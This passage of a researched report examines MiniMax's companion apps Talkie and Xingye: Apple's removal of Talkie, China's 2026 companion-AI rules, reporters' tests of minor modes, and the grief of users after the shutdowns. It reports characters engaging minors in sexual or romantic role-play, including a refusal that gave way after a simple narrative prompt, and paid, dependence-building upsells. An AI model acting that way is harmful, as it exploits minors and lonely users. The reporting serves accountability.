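Published dates for Apple's removal range from 17 to 26 November. CompanionHunt's tracking data, cited by Faisal, shows that Talkie disappeared between 17 and 18 November from all 51 storefronts that sold it. AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026) reported on Thursday 26 November that Apple said it had removed the app on "Wednesday", which would be 25 November. Caixin gives the date as 26 November.

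Caixin's date can't be right, because Faisal had already reported the removal on 25 November. The order of events also suggests an earlier date. The journalists gave Apple their evidence before publishing, and the app was missing the next day, according to 雷科技. The Bureau also noted that Talkie was still on Google Play "as of Tuesday", 24 November, which was worth checking mainly if Apple had already acted. Reuters seems to have reversed the order in saying that Apple removed the app after media reports.

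That makes 17–18 November the most likely date, though the evidence comes from one tracker. If it is right, the journalists contacted Apple about a week before publishing, which is a normal amount of time to give a company to respond. AppleInsider's "Wednesday" would ordinarily mean the 25th, but the 18th was also a Wednesday, and Apple may have meant that date.

Apple confirmed that the removal was global and gave sexual content as the reason. Its rules ban overtly sexual material regardless of an app's age rating, so Apple did not need to decide whether children had received the messages. The news reports do not include any comment from Apple on that part of the investigation.

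The investigation probably prompted the removal, given how quickly Apple acted, but Apple was already paying more attention to apps of this kind. Several AI companion and character-chat apps had left the App Store since mid-October, and Talkie was the biggest of them, according to Faisal. On 16 November Apple began requiring developers to declare whether their apps contain AI characters that can engage in sexual or romantic interaction, 雷科技 reports. Apps with such characters must be rated at least 18+. Talkie already had that rating, so the new rule didn't by itself require Apple to remove it. But SUBSUP, which had described the app to Apple's customers for a year or more as a set of tools for trying AI models, would have had to declare the romantic characters.

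### Google Play, the website and MiniMax's silence

As in 2024, copies of Talkie already on iPhones kept working, and Google left the app in its store. Kowalski's article of 28 November still describes it as listed there. Google's reasons aren't known.

Within days, Talkie also blocked people in Australia and the UK from its website, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). ABC and the Bureau are based in those countries, and both countries have a regulator with powers over online safety. No similar block is known in the United States, where one of the two families lived. The blocks applied to adults as well as children, possibly because Talkie had no quick way to tell them apart. It is unclear whether the blocks also affected people using the installed app.

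MiniMax said nothing publicly. It did not answer questions from ABC or Caixin and did not immediately respond to Reuters. The web blocks, which came without a public explanation, are the closest thing to a response.

Lawsuits may be one reason for the silence, since anything MiniMax said about its safeguards could be used in court. Katie had consulted a lawyer, and Gibbs Mura was looking for more families. Character.AI, Talkie's closest American competitor, stopped under-18s from chatting with its characters in 2025 after similar lawsuits, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to 雷科技.

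The Australian government was preparing a Digital Duty of Care law under which companion-app makers could face fines of up to A$100 million for failures around emotional dependence, according to Faisal. The maximum fine is more than three times what Talkie and Xingye together earned in 2024. A separate Australian code on children's online privacy, due to take effect in December, would set new limits on how services handle young people's data.

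MiniMax's technology also reaches children through products that Apple's decision doesn't affect. Haivivi, a Shenzhen company, uses it in BubblePal, a device that clips onto a stuffed animal and lets a child talk to the toy. 雷科技 reports that Haivivi sells BubblePal in the UK, the US and Canada for children as young as three. In the same week as the Talkie investigation, New York enacted a five-year moratorium on AI chatbots in children's toys.

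## How China has regulated Glow and Xingye

Glow, the app that MiniMax ran before Talkie and Xingye, spent only about six months in some Chinese app stores. According to press accounts, it launched in October 2022 and had about 5 million users in its first four months. It isn't clear whether this figure counts registered or active users.

### Why Glow disappeared

MiniMax withdrew Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, according to the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Glow's product manager told Chinese media that 80% of users had suggestive or sexually explicit conversations with characters they had created. The Star reported in 2024 that Glow and a rival, Alienchat, had gone from mainland stores, but gave no reason.

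The launch date, the user figure and the reason for the removal all come from press accounts. There is no known published order from a regulator, so MiniMax may have acted under pressure from officials or the app stores, or on its own. It is also unclear how the 80% figure was calculated. If it is roughly right, a strict filter would have interrupted most of Glow's users, and deleting a few bad characters would probably not have fixed the app.

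MiniMax then replaced Glow with Talkie abroad and Xingye in China. China's general rules for generative AI took effect between the two launches, on 15 August 2023. The rules require companies to moderate content and handle users' complaints, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. With two apps, MiniMax could apply Chinese content rules to Chinese users only, though the press accounts don't establish that this was why it released two apps.

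### The rules of July 2026

China had no rules specifically for companion apps until 2026, but officials could already act against them. In June 2025 the Shanghai internet regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a competitor of Xingye, over vulgar content that harmed minors, Sixth Tone reported.

The national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), then published draft rules for the whole sector on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. It issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July.

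The draft rules covered any product that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final rules cover only "sustained" emotional interaction and exempt customer service, work assistants and education. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft also banned services that simulate family members for elderly users and required human operators to step in when a user was at risk of suicide. Neither provision appears in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation of the final rules by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所.

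The strictest rules concern minors. Article 14 bans companies from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, even with a parent's consent. For other kinds of companion, children under 14 need a guardian's consent. Companies must also build a minor mode with reminders of reality and time-limit settings. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and cap spending.

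The rules' protections for minors depend on identifying them. The rules require "effective measures" to do this but don't name any, so a company can choose between an ID number, a face scan and software that checks chats for signs that a user is a minor. Once it identifies a minor, the company must switch the account to minor mode or take other measures that Chinese rules allow, and offer a way to appeal.

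For users of all ages, the rules prohibit "excessively" catering to people in ways that make them dependent or damage their real relationships. Companies may not make addiction or the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. MiniMax's stated aim of continuously deepening emotional bonds, which journalists found in documents about Talkie, would be awkward to defend under that rule. If a user seems dependent, the app must show a pop-up saying that the replies come from an AI. Everyone must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, not only users who seem addicted, as Sixth Tone reported. The app may not prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving.

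If a user appears to be in immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, the company must offer help and notify a guardian or emergency contact. It also needs separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information from chats.

Just Security, an American law and policy site, calls the rationale for the rules reasonable but criticises their broad wording and uneven application. The word "excessively" is an example of the broad wording. A companion has to please its user to some extent to be useful, and the rules don't say how much is excessive.

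The fines are small compared with what the apps earn. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the violation harmed someone's life or health. Talkie and Xingye together earned about $69,000 a day in the first nine months of 2025. Other laws can bring their own penalties, but the bigger threat in these rules is that officials can stop an app from registering new users or order it to shut down. App stores must also check whether a company has done the safety assessment for its companion app, and can refuse or remove the app if it breaks the rules. Any service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users needs an assessment, and Xingye is almost certainly far above both thresholds.

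### What Xingye changed

Reporters' tests are the best evidence of how MiniMax responded. *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (何, 2026) reports on tests of ten companion apps, including Xingye, just before the rules took effect. All ten had a minor mode, but only two verified identity, and Xingye wasn't one of them. None fully blocked intimate conversation with minors. The most striking failures were on other apps, where a character that refused to be a boyfriend would agree once the reporter typed that time had passed and the two had fallen in love.

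Xingye's minor mode looked fairly strict the day after the rules took effect, when Beijing Daily (北京日报) described it in *AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026). The mode asked for a guardian's name, ID number and phone number, locked minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and offered few characters, one of which ran a study challenge in a library. But new users could register and start chatting without immediately verifying their identity, so a teenager could avoid the restrictions by not turning the mode on.

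A second report by Beijing Daily (北京日报), *AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), found that the number Xingye's website gave for reporting harmful content was out of service. After a little more than ten exchanges with a new character, the app displayed a notice that it had recorded "new secrets" and charged 400 diamonds, about 4 yuan or 60 cents, to read them. A character's confession of love cost 200 diamonds. The new rules don't ban such paid extras, but they ban manipulating people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. A regulator could argue that selling a lonely user a love confession comes close to that.

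The most detailed later test may also have been of Xingye. In August, *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), a report by 贝壳财经, the Beijing News's finance desk, described an unnamed app with the same night-time lockout and price per unit of virtual currency as Xingye, and a similar study-challenge character. These matches mean the app was probably Xingye, but they don't prove it. The app limited minors to two hours a day and stopped them from searching for or creating characters. Yet in minor mode, a character from a story about a gifted inventor played along as the reporter's girlfriend and called the reporter "husband".

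A girl in her last year of middle school told the reporters that the same app had started requiring ID. She got past the requirement with the ID numbers of her father, mother and sister, and kept three adult accounts as well as her minor account. The app didn't check faces. She said she chatted for two or three hours on school days and at least five on holidays, and that her parents didn't know.

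### The shutdowns and the argument over them

ByteDance and Alibaba went further than the rules required. On the evening of 15 July, they switched off the user-made characters in their general assistants, Doubao and Qwen, for adults as well as children. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported their plans ten days before the rules took effect. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its assistant, Yuanbao, on 30 June.

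ByteDance gave Doubao's users until 15 October to move their characters to Maoxiang, its dedicated companion app, before it deleted the characters from Doubao, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026). Maoxiang stayed open, which shows that companion apps for adults remained legal. Doubao had 382 million monthly active users by June, and ByteDance may have found it easier to move the characters to a smaller app than to identify every minor on Doubao. Xingye was one of the apps people discussed most as a place to move their characters, so the rules probably brought MiniMax some users.

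The government justifies its rules partly as a way to protect children. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), an official acknowledged the benefits of humanlike AI in education and elderly care but was concerned about minors' mental well-being and data security. *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. The survey cannot show whether AI made them feel that way or whether unhappy children turned to it.

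Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older people easily become attached to AI because it is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. A teenager who gets used to that may find real friends, who argue and get tired, harder to deal with. Voluntary measures had also done little. *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, a commentary from the state-media outlet 环球网, argued that existing minor modes were often a formality and that companies profited from children's wish for affection. The reporters' tests in July support the criticism of minor modes.

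Users' objections mostly concern adults. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when a company shut him down. A graduate student from Kunming told Sixth Tone that her character had pulled her out of self-doubt. She understood that companies had to follow regulations, but objected to a blunt shutdown that ignored what users had put into the relationship. Other people had used characters to talk to dead relatives, or to get through a first job in a city where they had no friends.

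Some users deleted the apps in protest, while others uploaded old chats to rival services to try to bring a character back. A social media campaign urged people to phone the authorities and the companies. Some suspected that the government wanted women to give up virtual boyfriends and have children, but they offered no evidence, and the rules don't mention births. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan who studies AI companionship, wanted better regulation instead of outright bans, with ways for users to save memories, move characters and mourn them.

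One woman's experience supports both sides of the debate over limits. She had modelled a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said the chats became an addiction and made her cling to the past. When Doubao removed the character, she was overwhelmed by grief, and she would gladly pay to have the feature back. Limits might have helped her earlier, but a sudden shutdown was about the worst way to end the chats.

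### A 15-year-old on Xingye and on Talkie

Talkie and Xingye had different stated rules for teenagers in autumn 2026, even though MiniMax ran both apps on the same model. Most of the details come from store pages and reporters' tests rather than the apps' terms of service. The Xingye tests date from July, so MiniMax may have tightened that app's restrictions since then. The test of Talkie's teenager mode is even older.

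| | Xingye | Talkie | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a 15-year-old join? | Yes, in minor mode | Yes where the minimum is 14, no where it is 16 | Unclear; Talkie's limit varied by country |
| Proof of age | None at first for new users; minor mode asks for a guardian's ID | Self-declared age | Chinese law, which MiniMax applied loosely |
| Virtual partners | Illegal for minors | A character in teenager mode took part in sexual role-play | Chinese law |
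| Night-time use | Locked from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | No known lockout | MiniMax's choice or other Chinese rules |
| New iPhone download | No removal reported | Impossible after Apple's removal in November | Apple's rules |

Xingye was much more restrictive for 15-year-olds who gave their true age, but the difference nearly disappeared for those who lied, because both apps let new users start without proving their age.

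Chinese law required MiniMax to restrict Xingye, but it doesn't explain why the company left Talkie so open. The Chinese rules cover only services offered to the public inside China, and Latham & Watkins thinks they probably don't apply to providers outside the country. Chinese ID checks would be useless for most of Talkie's users. But MiniMax didn't need ID checks to limit users who said they were teenagers to a short list of study characters and lock them out at night. It had already built both features for Xingye, and no known law or store rule stopped it from adding them to Talkie.
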